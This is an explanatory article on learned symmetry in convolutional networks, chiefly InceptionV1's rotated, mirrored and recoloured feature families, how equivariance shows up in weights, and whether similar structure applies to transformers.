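# Symmetry in the circuits of vision networks, and whether it simplifies transformers too

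## Convolutional networks, circuits and symmetry

A convolutional neural network is a computer program, most often used for images, that applies the same small grids of numbers at every position of a picture. A training algorithm adjusts these numbers using a large collection of labelled photographs until the network's answers mostly match the labels. The result is millions of unexplained numbers, and interpretability is the attempt to work out what they compute.

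*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier in which many detectors are transformed copies of one another. The copies detect the same thing at another angle, in mirror image, at another size or in another colour, and the weights between them repeat in the same pattern. Where this holds, someone who understands one copy and the rule that produces the others understands the whole set. "Symmetry" can mean several things, however, and both how much work this saves and whether anything similar holds for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, depend on which meaning is used.

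### Neurons, channels and kernels

A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the activations of the layer before it. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. In the vision networks discussed here, that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which sets negative totals to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An active neuron excites a neuron in the next layer if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

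In a convolutional layer the neurons sit on a grid that corresponds to the picture, and each grid position holds many numbers, one per channel. A single channel is therefore a map, recording how strongly one detector responds at each place. The connection from one input channel to one output channel is a kernel, a small grid of weights such as 5×5. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, write the operation as

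(K ⋆ h)ⱼ(p) = Σᵤ Σₖ Kⱼₖ(u) · hₖ(p + u)

Here h is the input, p a position, k an input channel, j an output channel, and u runs over the offsets inside the kernel's window. To find the value of channel j at p, the layer multiplies each kernel's weights by the activations in the patch around p and sums the products over the patch and all input channels. It then adds a bias and applies ReLU. The weights don't depend on p, so the layer uses the same kernels at every position in the image.

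Strictly speaking, each position in each channel is a separate neuron. But all positions in a channel share the same weights, so interpretability researchers usually call the whole channel a neuron. The word has that meaning below in discussions of convolutional networks.

### InceptionV1

Most of the early work on symmetry concerns one network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) presented this 22-layer network in *Going deeper with convolutions* as the first version of a design codenamed Inception. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* notes that it won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge. ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs, and programs in the challenge had to choose one of 1,000 categories for each photograph. Around a hundred of the categories are dog breeds, which is why so many of the network's neurons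 respond to fur and snouts.

An image passes through three ordinary convolutional layers, conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2, then a series of larger modules that begins with mixed3a, mixed3b and mixed4a. The grid gets coarser and the number of channels grows, from 256 channels on a 28×28 grid in mixed3a to 480 on the same grid in mixed3b and 512 on a 14×14 grid in mixed4a. The layers up to mixed3b, which researchers call "early vision", have 1,056 channels in total. Distill, the online journal that published the 2020 work, puts the whole network at around 10,000 unique neurons. The layer outputs in Szegedy and colleagues' table add up to only 5,808, so the larger number presumably includes channels inside the modules.

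Each module in InceptionV1 runs several convolutions side by side, with kernels of different sizes, and joins their outputs. In the 3×3 and 5×5 branches, a 1×1 convolution first reduces the input to fewer channels. The 5×5 grids of weights that researchers publish for pairs of neurons are generally the product of both steps. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Zoom In* that this ignores the ReLU between them.

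### Features and circuits

*Zoom In* also defined the basic terms. A feature is a property of the input that a neuron responds to, such as the presence of a wheel. More generally, a feature can belong to a direction in a layer's activations, which is a weighted combination of neurons. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. A family is a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. The standard example is the curve detectors in mixed3b, which respond to one kind of curve at different angles.

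A car detector in mixed4c, two modules after mixed4a, shows how to interpret a circuit. Its inputs include neurons that detect wheels and neurons that detect car windows. The kernel from a wheel neuron excites the car neuron when wheels appear at the bottom of the patch, and the kernel from a window neuron excites it when windows appear at the top. Someone who knows what the neurons at both ends detect can read the weights between them as a description of where the parts of a car go.

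In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of having its own. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They suggest that it lets a network hold more features than it has neurons, and that it does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. A neuron can then respond to unrelated things. For example, one in mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Anyone who counts the members of a family in a layer neuron by neuron could miss a member stored this way.

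How well any of this describes real networks was disputed in 2020, and *Zoom In* labels its own central claims speculative. It offers a test in their defence. A person who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when someone edits its weights.

Before any such test, a researcher needs a guess about what a neuron detects, and feature visualisation is a common source of guesses. The method starts from an image of random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) ran 2,560 such steps for each image, and for most images they maximised a whole channel rather than a single position. Without further constraints, the procedure produces fine-grained static that excites the neuron strongly but resembles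 no photograph. They therefore moved and rescaled the image, and rotated it by up to five degrees, before every step, which favours patterns that survive small disturbances. They also changed how the optimisation represents an image so that fine detail no longer dominates. The resulting picture can mislead because it shows only one strong stimulus. For example, a unit in mixed4a produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they generated several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture turned out to be a better description. Photographs from the dataset supported this description, including one of a spoon with a furry-looking surface.

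### Groups, invariance and equivariance

In mathematics, a symmetry of an object is a transformation that leaves it unchanged. A square has four rotational symmetries: turns of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Any two of these turns in succession are equivalent to one of the four, the turn of 0 degrees does nothing, and every turn has a partner that undoes it. A set of transformations with these properties is a group. (The formal definition also requires associativity, which means that when three transformations are combined in order, combining the first two first gives the same result as combining the last two first.) Shifts of an infinite grid by whole numbers of cells also form a group. Adding two shifts gives another shift, and shifting back by the same distance undoes a shift.

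What matters for a network is how its activations change when the input does. Let x be an image, f the map from images to activations, and g a member of some group. The function f is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every g in the group and every x. The left side transforms the image and then runs the network. The right side runs the network on the original image and then transforms the activations. The two transformations need not look alike. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, give them separate symbols for this reason, and require only that each respects the way the group's members combine. With g a rotation, the left side might turn a photograph while the right side moves activations from one neuron to another in a list.

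Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which transforming the input leaves the output unchanged, so that f(g·x) = f(x). For example, a neuron that detects small circles should respond equally however the image is rotated about the circle's centre. Cohen and Welling consider equivariance more useful for most purposes inside a network, because invariant detectors discard the information needed to check how parts are arranged. If the eye and mouth detectors gave the same output wherever the eyes and mouth were, later layers could not distinguish a face from a jumble of its parts.

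Translation is the first example. If the input shifts by t, the value formerly at p − t is now at p. The convolution at position p is then a sum of terms K(u) · h(p − t + u), which is exactly what the unshifted input gave at p − t. The output therefore also shifts by t and is otherwise unchanged. ReLU acts on each position separately, so it preserves this property, and so does a stack of such layers.

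Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately. *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (2024) points out that conventional convolutional networks are only approximately translation equivariant because images have edges and corners, where the window extends past the image. Coarser grids add another error, because a shift of one cell in mixed3b corresponds to half a cell in mixed4a, where only whole-cell shifts are possible.

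Cohen and Welling show that a single convolutional channel is generally not equivariant to rotation. Rotating an image and then applying a kernel gives the same result as applying the kernel, turned the opposite way, to the original image and then rotating the output. For most kernels, this differs from applying the unturned kernel and rotating the output. They also observe, anticipating much of the later work, that if an ordinary network happens to learn rotated copies of one kernel, the stack of channels is equivariant as a whole even though no single channel is. When the image rotates by 90 degrees, each copy's map rotates too and moves to the channel of the next copy. However, nothing in the architecture requires a network to learn such copies.

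### What convolution already saves

The architecture of a convolutional network does require translation symmetry. Olah and colleagues express this as an equation between weights. The weight from channel a at one position to channel b at another stays the same if both positions shift by the same amount. This is called weight tying, and it greatly reduces the number of weights. On a 28×28 grid, which has 784 positions, connecting every position of one channel to every position of another would take 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. Restricting each output position to a 5×5 window reduces this to 28 × 28 × 25 = 19,600, ignoring the edges. Weight tying reduces it further to 25, because every window uses the same weights.

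Only the last step, from 19,600 to 25, comes from symmetry. It reduces the work of interpreting the network by the same factor as the memory the network uses, because there is one kernel to examine where there could have been 784, each slightly different after training. Olah and colleagues consider this one of their biggest and least discussed advantages over neuroscientists. They say a student of biological vision faces tens of thousands of translated copies of a feature that a convolutional network represents with a single neuron, and they doubt that a systematic understanding of InceptionV1 would be plausible without this difference.

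### Three things called symmetry

Weight tying is a symmetry that the designer writes into the program, so it holds exactly whatever the training data contain. Finding the same kernel at every position of a convolutional network is therefore not evidence about what the network learned.

The repetition that Olah and colleagues reported arises during training. Nothing in InceptionV1's architecture forces the weights of one curve detector to resemble those of another, but after training they do, up to a rotation. The weight between two features roughly equals the weight between their transformed versions: W(a → b) ≈ W(T(a) → T(b)), where T is a transformation such as a rotation or reflection. A circuit with this property is called an equivariant circuit. The equation for convolution has the same form, but this one is approximate, and checking whether it holds requires inspecting the weights.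 Which symmetries are built in and which are learned depends on the architecture. For example, a fully connected network has no weight tying, but when trained on images it also learns similar edge filters at different positions, so its translated copies are learned rather than built in.

Relabelling neurons is a different kind of symmetry. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of parameters but not the function the network computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys transformations of this kind. In ReLU networks, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c also leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t). In a convolutional layer, both operations act on whole channels. A plain layer of 256 channels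 has 256! orderings, a number with 507 digits, and they all give the same function.

For ReLU networks made of fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, Deng and colleagues prove that every symmetry given by a single smooth rule for all possible weights is a reordering combined with positive rescalings. (The rule must be quasianalytic, which means that its Taylor series at any one point determines it everywhere.) Particular networks can have additional symmetries, for instance where a neuron never activates and its outgoing weights make no difference, but these depend on the network's specific weights and do not extend to a rule for all weights.

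A convolutional network with random weights already has tied kernels, and relabelling its units in any way does not change its output. It does not yet have copies of a curve detector at different orientations. Of these three kinds of symmetry, only the repetition of detectors is learned in training, and the name "symmetry in circuits" refers to this repetition.

The arbitrary order of neurons in a layer makes the symmetry harder to find. Members of a family can sit at scattered indices, so a researcher has to collect and sort them before any pattern shows. The scale of a neuron is also partly arbitrary, so the weights of two true copies may match only up to a constant factor.

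### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words in a language model and usually square patches of the image in a vision transformer. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Every layer uses the vectors as input and adds its result back to them. The vector at each token's position, as it is updated through the network, is known as the residual stream.

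Two kinds of layer alternate. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) treats each position on its own: one matrix of weights, a nonlinear function, a second matrix. Its hidden neurons are much like those described above. Attention moves information between positions. Each position produces a query, a key and a value by multiplying its vector with three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score. After division by √d_k, where d_k is the length of the keys, a function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the position receives the average of the values under those weights. With the vectors stacked as the rows of a matrix X, this is

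softmax( XW_Q (XW_K)ᵀ / √d_k ) XW_V

A layer runs several such heads in parallel, and a further matrix combines their outputs.

Nothing in the formula refers to where a token stands. Shuffle the tokens and the outputs shuffle in the same way, which is equivariance again, imposed by the architecture, with reorderings as the group. For language and images alike that is too much symmetry, so transformers add a positional encoding, information about each token's place that enters with the vectors or inside the attention scores. (Language models also have a mask that stops a position from attending to later tokens, and the mask breaks the symmetry too.)

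Transformers keep some weight tying, since they apply the same matrices at every position. But after the step that cuts an image into patches, they have no kernels, the small spatial grids of weights between two features that a researcher could print, rotate and compare with their neighbours. Attention weights can also change in far more ways than the weights of a ReLU layer without affecting the output. Zhao and colleagues show that one can replace W_Q by W_Q g⁻¹ and W_K by W_K gᵀ, for any invertible matrix g of the right size, because g cancels in the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. A single coordinate of a query or key therefore has no fixed meaning in this standard form of attention. To find repeated weights there, researchers have to work with the product, or with directions in the residual stream that another method has identified.

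## Families of rotated, mirrored, rescaled and recoloured features

Single neurons in InceptionV1 often have a recognisable meaning, so researchers could look for families by inspecting neurons one at a time. Researchers at OpenAI sorted all the early-vision neurons into groups by hand, using feature visualisations, the photographs that excited each neuron most, and its connections to neighbouring layers. They suspected some groups reflect real structure in the network but described many others as categories of convenience, so the evidence for individual families varies a good deal.

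### Rotation

Rotated copies are most common in early vision. The first layer, conv2d0, consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which are small patterns of parallel light and dark stripes that each respond to edges at one angle. In conv2d2, about a quarter of the neurons detect lines, and some detect tiny curves. Mixed3a has detectors for the transition between fine and coarse texture at many angles. Mixed3b has ten curve detectors, as well as families for object boundaries, sharp bumps in an outline and parted fur.

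The number of rotated copies in a complete family depends on the pattern. A straight line looks the same after a turn of 180 degrees, so a detector for lines at 10 degrees also detects lines at 190 degrees, and the family repeats after half a turn. A curve bulges the opposite way after half a turn, so its family repeats only after 360 degrees. Olah and colleagues also found detectors for hatched textures that repeat after 90 degrees.

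By the orbit-stabiliser theorem in group theory, the number of distinct copies of a pattern equals the number of transformations in the group divided by the number that leave the pattern unchanged. There are twelve rotations in steps of 30 degrees. Only the rotation of 0 degrees leaves a curve unchanged, so a full family has twelve curve detectors. Two rotations leave a line unchanged, which gives six line detectors, and four leave a square hatching unchanged, which gives three hatching detectors.

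Rotating an edge by 180 degrees moves its dark side from the left to the right, for example, and the Gabor filters in conv2d0 come in pairs with opposite weights to detect both versions. Neurons in conv2d1 combine the two filters in a pair and respond whichever side is dark. Like line detectors, these edge detectors are unchanged by a 180-degree rotation.

The ten curve detectors would be exactly equivariant only if their preferred orientations were spaced 36 degrees apart. Their actual orientations leave gaps, and neurons that respond to two different curves help fill them. Gorton (2024) later searched these layers for features spread over several neurons.

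### Size, colour and mirror images

Copies of a feature at different scales usually sit in different layers. Conv2d2 has a single detector for very small circles, mixed3a has several for small circles, and mixed4a has detectors for large ones. This is partly because each position in a later layer depends on a wider patch of the image. The spread across layers also makes scale fit the formal definition less well than rotation does. Enlarging a picture of a circle moves the strongest response to a later layer instead of to another channel in the same layer. A scale family also has a smallest and a largest member, whereas repeated rotation eventually returns to the starting orientation.

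Hues form a ring because each is an angle on the colour wheel, with opposite hues 180 degrees apart. Colour centre-surround neurons respond to one hue in the middle of a patch and the opposite hue around it. Olah and colleagues found versions for different hues up to the seventh or eighth layer of InceptionV1. The hues are not always neatly spaced, and some neurons respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red.

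Colour-contrast detectors, which are very common in early vision, vary in both hue and orientation. They respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. The two variations interact:

(hue + 180°, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180°)

For example, a detector might respond to red on the right and cyan on the left. Changing each hue to its opposite has the same effect as rotating the pattern by half a turn, since both put cyan on the right and red on the left.

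Eight hues and eight orientations, both in steps of 45 degrees, give 8 × 8 = 64 possible labels. Shifting both hue and orientation by 180 degrees leaves the pattern unchanged, so each detector has two labels and a complete family has only 32 distinct detectors. A researcher who expected 64 neurons would wrongly conclude that half the family was missing. The orbit-stabiliser theorem gives the same count by dividing the 64 combined transformations by the two that leave the pattern unchanged, which are the 180-degree shift and doing nothing. Going through all eight orientations for the hues 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees lists every detector once. Hue 180 repeats the detectors of hue 0, with their orientation labels shifted by 180 degrees.

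In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and horizontally mirrored pairs become common. Olah and colleagues' examples include detectors for dog snouts that face left or right, for a human beside an animal, and for S-shaped curves. No rotation turns an S into its mirror image, so reflection is a separate transformation. A simple arc is mirror-symmetric, so its reflection is a rotated copy, and reflection adds nothing to the family of curve detectors. Olah and colleagues traced separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads through three layers, after which neurons respond to both.

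A mirrored pair reduces the work of analysis less than a rotation family does. Studying one curve detector could be enough to understand ten, while studying one snout detector is enough to understand two.

Some families contain features that are not related by an exact transformation. InceptionV1 has dog-head detectors for short and long snouts, and matching detectors for humans and dogs. In a network trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, Olah and colleagues found neurons that differ by camera perspective. They concede that few people would classically call these cases equivariance, but think they are essentially the same phenomenon. These looser cases are harder to test. A researcher can rotate any photograph of a curve and predict which neuron should respond next, but no standard operation lengthens a dog's snout without changing anything else.

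### Testing the curve detectors

Neurons whose feature visualisations look alike might still behave differently. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b are the most thoroughly checked. They respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and a little more strongly when the two sides of the curve differ in colour. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. Three concern the weights and four concern behaviour: feature visualisations, photographs from the dataset, drawn curves and rotated photographs.

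Rotating photographs tests the equivariance equation most directly. The OpenAI researchers took images that excited one curve detector, rotated them step by step and recorded how all ten neurons responded. Each neuron responded most strongly at its preferred orientation, and its response fell smoothly on either side. As one neuron's response faded, the next one's grew, as expected if the neurons are rotated versions of the same detector.

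The researchers examined one neuron in mixed3b, written 3b:379, more closely. Its value before the ReLU averages about −200, and it fires in only 11% of cases across the dataset. Strong activations came from curves close to the one in its feature visualisation, and weak ones from curves that were too flat or at a slightly wrong angle. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. Many of the images that activated the neuron most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers calculated which neurons in the previous layer had contributed to each response, and these contributions traced the curved edge.

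One of the researchers then labelled more than 800 images by hand, a fixed number from each band of activation, without seeing the neuron's activations. He sorted them into curves at the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing orientation, and unrelated images. The labels separated clearly by activation, although he had labelled some images that excited the neuron as "unrelated". The contributions from the previous layer showed faint curves in many of these, so the human labels contain errors too.

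Strong activations are so rare that they hardly register in a simple count of images. The researchers therefore also weighted each activation by its size. A neuron's expected activation is

E[a] = Σ a · p(a)

where a is an activation and p(a) is how often it occurs. Curves and imperfect curves supplied 55% of this total for 3b:379. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. That is plausible given the faint curves they found, but 45% is a large remainder, and the labels alone cannot settle what it consists of. In addition, most images with the label "curve" produced little or no activation. The researchers put this down at least partly to mislabelling and did not report what share of all curves the neuron detects.

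Drawn curves avoid the labelling problem because whoever draws them knows their exact orientation and radius. The researchers varied both and found activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. The neuron responded to a wider range of orientations when the curve was tighter, which makes sense because a tight arc contains more directions than a shallow one, and a complete circle contains them all. Filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference.

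The researchers also drew angles to test whether the neuron responds to any shape that points the right way. An angle excited the neuron when one side lined up with the preferred curve, and most strongly when both did. As they rounded the corner in stages, the strongest response increased each time. A long straight edge produced a partial response within a narrow range of orientations, as one might expect of a curve with a very large radius.

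Barely perceptible changes in the orientation or radius of the drawn curves could alter a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The researchers call the neurons fragile, and saw the same problem as early as the edge detectors in conv2d1. The symmetry between curve detectors is reliable for the broad shape of their responses, but a prediction for a particular image made by rotating one neuron's response could be far off.

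Curve detectors also exist in the neighbouring layers, but some are less selective than others. Those in conv2d2 and mixed3a, unlike those in mixed3b, also respond weakly to curves 180 degrees from their preferred orientation. In mixed4a, some apparent curve detectors are better described as object detectors. Neuron 4a:406, for instance, seems to detect upward-facing curves, but the photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The researchers acknowledge that whether such a neuron belongs to the curve family is a judgement call.

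### High-low frequency detectors

People might guess that a vision network would detect curves, but *Zoom In* also described a family that its researchers had not expected, which *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) examined in detail. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a respond when brightness changes over short distances on one side of a patch (high spatial frequency) and over longer distances on the other (low spatial frequency). In photographs, this often happens where a sharp texture, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head or the latticework of a microphone, appears against a blurred background.

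These neurons detect more than the edges of objects. One of them also responded to the border between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen, which are parts of the same object. Feature visualisations supported the simpler description that the neurons detect a contrast between fine and coarse patterns. Even when the procedure had to produce several images that differed from one another, all of them kept this contrast.

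The tests with artificial images resembled those for curves. The researchers placed a high-frequency pattern next to a low-frequency one, rotated the pair, and varied the ratio of the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered all 360 degrees. Their responses don't repeat after 180 degrees because half a turn swaps the fine and coarse sides. Many neurons in the next layer respond about equally to either arrangement. For example, a detector for vertical object boundaries responds whether the fine texture is on the left or the right, so it has the 180-degree symmetry that its inputs lack.

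### The same families in other networks

Olah and colleagues showed both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in three networks besides InceptionV1: AlexNet, which won the ImageNet challenge in 2012; VGG19, a deeper stack of plain convolutional layers; and ResNetV2-50, in which blocks of layers add their results to their inputs. They had also seen some of the same low-level features in networks trained on Places365. These findings suggest that the families are not an accident of one training run, but Olah and colleagues called the evidence "anecdotal" because they had not compared features across networks systematically. Even highly correlated activations don't show that two neurons detect the same feature, since one may detect fur texture and the other dogs' bodies.

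*High-Low Frequency Detectors* found individual neurons of this kind in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In each network, they formed a family that covered the full circle of directions and appeared between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. A version of AlexNet trained on scenes had candidates for at least three directions. These results make it less likely that the family depends on one architecture or on ImageNet's many dog images. But the comparison covers only a few networks and does not measure how often such a family fails to appear.

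Orientation and colour families recur as well. AlexNet's early layers are split into two branches. *Branch Specialization* reports that, in the first layer, one branch has black-and-white Gabor filters and the other has low-frequency colour detectors. InceptionV1's first layer has a similar mixture of features, but they are not separated into branches. The article also reports specialised branches in a wide range of models.

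Entezari and Bair (2019), in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, described what seem to be the same detectors in AlexNet a few months before *Zoom In* appeared. Because they found them independently, their result is better evidence than a search by people who already knew what they hoped to find. They started from an experiment on monkeys in which some neurons in V4, a mid-level visual area, responded more to blurred shapes than to sharp ones. They showed AlexNet 362 shapes at seven levels of blur, then searched about 36 million patches of photographs for those that most excited or suppressed each neuron in the second convolutional layer.

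Some neurons responded to a boundary between a blurred region and a sharp one, at a particular orientation. The blurred shapes were a poor test for these neurons, because blurring the whole image raises the response on one side and lowers it on the other. Entezari and Bair therefore inspected all 256 neurons in the layer by eye. They judged that 36 of them, or 14%, mainly detect such boundaries, and that another 16 do so secondarily. They note that these counts are subjective, and they did not test whether the neurons form a complete set of rotations.

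### A parallel in the mouse

Entezari and Bair predicted that similar cells might exist in the visual cortex. *Zoom In* mentions the same possibility, which some neuroscientists had suggested to its authors. It argues that finding a previously unknown biological feature this way would be extremely strong evidence that different vision systems learn the same features. Neuroscientists had already found cells in cats that respond to boundaries between textures of equal brightness, so the prediction was not entirely new.

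Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found a close relative of the high-low frequency detector in mice, described in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed mice 5,100 photographs, recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area that processes images, and trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response. They used the networks to generate 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible while still producing at least 85% of the neuron's maximum predicted response. The next day they showed these images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons, the images produced on average 75% of the response to the single most exciting image, a little below the prediction.

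For many neurons, the 20 images had two distinct parts. One part contained nearly the same pattern in every image, and the other could contain any piece of a certain texture. When the researchers built new images with this two-part structure, the real neurons responded 86% as strongly as they had to the original 20. Images made entirely of texture produced only 31% of the original response. In about three quarters of the neurons, the textured part had the higher spatial frequency.

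Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors. The resemblance is incomplete, because the low-frequency side of a mouse neuron requires a particular pattern, while the detectors in InceptionV1 respond to low frequencies more generally. The experiments also examine what single neurons respond to, so they are stronger evidence that the feature recurs than that a family of rotated copies does.

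The evidence that these mouse neurons detect boundaries is less direct, because it comes from the predictive networks rather than recordings. Ding and colleagues took outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with different striped patterns. The networks predicted that 99.1% of the neurons would respond most to an image containing a boundary. The two sides of that boundary differed only in spatial frequency for 39.2% of the neurons, only in stripe orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Simulated classical cells, which respond to stripes at one angle, mostly responded best to a single striped pattern without a boundary, so the test images would not produce this result in just any edge-sensitive cell.

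## How the symmetry appears in the weights

When researchers rotated photographs, InceptionV1's curve detectors responded like rotated copies of one another. Olah and colleagues found that the detectors' weights also roughly match once they are turned to the same orientation, as one would expect given that a neuron's behaviour comes from its weights. Matching weights are more informative than matching behaviour because they also show how the network builds each copy from the layer before.

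The weights between two convolutional layers form a table with four indices: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain how to read it in *Visualizing Weights*. Choosing one input channel and one output channel leaves a single kernel, which can be shown as a small picture with one colour for excitation and another for inhibition. The kernels between two families can be arranged in a grid, with a row for each member of one family and a column for each member of the other. Feature visualisations in the margins label the rows and columns.

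A layer has too many kernels to show them all, so researchers usually start with the largest weights. Voss and colleagues admit that they do not know how much the many small weights matter. The patterns below therefore concern strong connections between neurons that researchers chose to study.

### The weight rule

The rule for an equivariant circuit is W(a → b) ≈ W(T(a) → T(b)), where a and b are features in neighbouring layers, W is the weight between them, and T is a transformation. Hue is the easiest case. Suppose each layer has eight detectors for hues 45 degrees apart, and T rotates every hue by 45 degrees. The weight from hue 0 to hue 90 then equals the weight from 45 to 135, from 90 to 180, and so on, because the weight depends only on the difference between the two hues. The 64 connections have only eight possible differences, so eight weights are enough to describe them all.

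Rotation is harder because it also changes where features are in the image. If a car detector requires wheels below windows, a detector for cars on their side requires wheels to the left or right of the windows. Rotating the features without rotating the kernel would put the wheels in the wrong place.

The exact condition follows from the formula for convolution. Write h(a; p) for the activation of input feature a at position p, and K(a → b; u) for the weight at offset u in the kernel from a to b. Before the bias and the ReLU, output feature b at position p has the value

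Σₐ Σᵤ K(a → b; u) · h(a; p + u)

Let R be the rotation of positions that goes with T. When the picture rotates, the activation that feature a had at p + u moves to feature T(a) at Rp + Ru. The value of output feature T(b) at Rp is therefore

Σₐ Σᵤ K(T(a) → T(b); Ru) · h(a; p + u)

Equivariance requires the two sums to be equal. If that is to hold for every possible pattern of activations, the weights must agree term by term:

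K(T(a) → T(b); Ru) = K(a → b; u)

The kernel between two rotated features must be the original kernel, rotated. The biases of b and T(b) must also be equal. A layer that meets both conditions is equivariant, and remains so after the ReLU.

The phrase "every possible pattern" matters because some combinations of activations may never occur in real photographs, and weights that affect only those combinations could break the rule without any visible effect. Similar behaviour on photographs therefore doesn't guarantee similar weights.

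On a square grid, only rotations by multiples of a quarter turn can satisfy the rule exactly. A quarter turn moves the cell at (x, y) to another cell, at (−y, x). A turn of 45 degrees moves the cell at (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71), which is between cells, and moves the corner of a 5×5 kernel at (2, 2) to about (0, 2.83), which is outside the kernel. Reflections in the grid's vertical, horizontal and diagonal axes also map it onto itself. Among ten curve detectors spaced exactly 36 degrees apart, some pairs would differ by a half turn but none by a quarter turn, so most of their kernels could match only after a researcher interpolated between cells.

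*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a network is equivariant as a whole and its weights are "identifiable", then each layer is equivariant too, so one layer cannot break the symmetry and the next repair it. For ordinary fully connected networks, "identifiable" roughly means that any two sets of weights that compute the same function differ only by a relabelling and rescaling of hidden neurons, leaving aside inactive and duplicate neurons. The idea of the proof is that rotating the input and undoing the rotation at the output changes the first and last layers' weights but not the function. By identifiability, some relabelling and rescaling of the hidden neurons must account for the change, and this gives the transformation T in each hidden layer.

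A rotation of the input then permutes and rescales hidden neurons, as expected if they form families of copies. Mathematicians have established identifiability for activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, but it remains an open problem for ReLU. The theorem also assumes that the whole network is exactly equivariant, which nobody has shown for InceptionV1. Researchers therefore had to look at the weights to find out whether the rule holds there.

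### From invariant to equivariant features

The simplest equivariant circuits start from features that have no orientation. If rotation leaves the input feature a unchanged, then T(a) = a and the rule becomes

K(a → T(b); Ru) = K(a → b; u)

The same input connects to every member of the output family, and its kernel turns with the member.

The high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a get their orientation from the placement of inputs that have none, rather than from earlier neurons that were already oriented. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows this by examining the weights from conv2d2. Most of the inputs to neuron 3a:110 either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right or do the reverse. One of these groups responds to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. The other detectors use the same two groups of inputs, and only the spatial patterns of the weights differ.

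The researchers then checked the grouping with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of numbers by a few simpler pieces. Applied to six of the fifteen detectors with two pieces, it gives

K(c → j; u) ≈ H(c) · Sⱼ(u) + L(c) · S′ⱼ(u)

Here c is a channel of conv2d2 and j is a detector. H(c) and L(c) measure how much the channel belongs to the high-frequency and low-frequency groups. They can't be negative, and they are the same for all detectors. Sⱼ and S′ⱼ are the spatial patterns for detector j, and their entries can be positive or negative.

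The two patterns were nearly opposite, so coarse texture excites a detector where fine texture inhibits it. If they were exact opposites, the formula would reduce to (H(c) − L(c)) · Sⱼ(u). If the patterns for different detectors were also exact rotations of one another, one list of channels and one spatial pattern would describe the whole family.

To test whether H and L represent fine and coarse texture in general, the researchers drew single-frequency patterns at different frequencies and orientations. Each group's combined response varied with frequency but changed little with orientation, as an invariant feature should.

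The same method recovered a high-frequency and a low-frequency group in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and the researchers note that the result does not depend on InceptionV1's design. That design could partly account for the clean split in InceptionV1, because a 1×1 convolution followed by a 3×3 one already resembles a factorisation.

Neuron 181 in conv2d2 looked like an exception among the inputs because it detects a contrast between textures and already has an orientation. If 3a:70 used that orientation, the kernel between them should contain a solid positive stripe down the middle. Instead, it resembles the kernels from the fine-texture group. The researchers suggest that neuron 181 may respond more strongly to high frequencies, so it seems to contribute mainly as a texture detector.

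The rule takes the same form for reflections. Olah and colleagues found this in a mirrored pair of neurons that detect a human beside an animal. Human detectors excite each neuron on the side where the human belongs and inhibit it on the other, while other inputs, mainly dog detectors, do the opposite. The kernels for one neuron are therefore mirror images of the kernels for the other.

### From equivariant to invariant features

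Networks also use oriented features to build features without an orientation. In this case T(b) = b, and the rule becomes

K(T(a) → b; Ru) = K(a → b; u)

This is the previous equation with inputs and outputs exchanged. The exchange transposes the grid of kernels, so the row of rotating patterns becomes a column.

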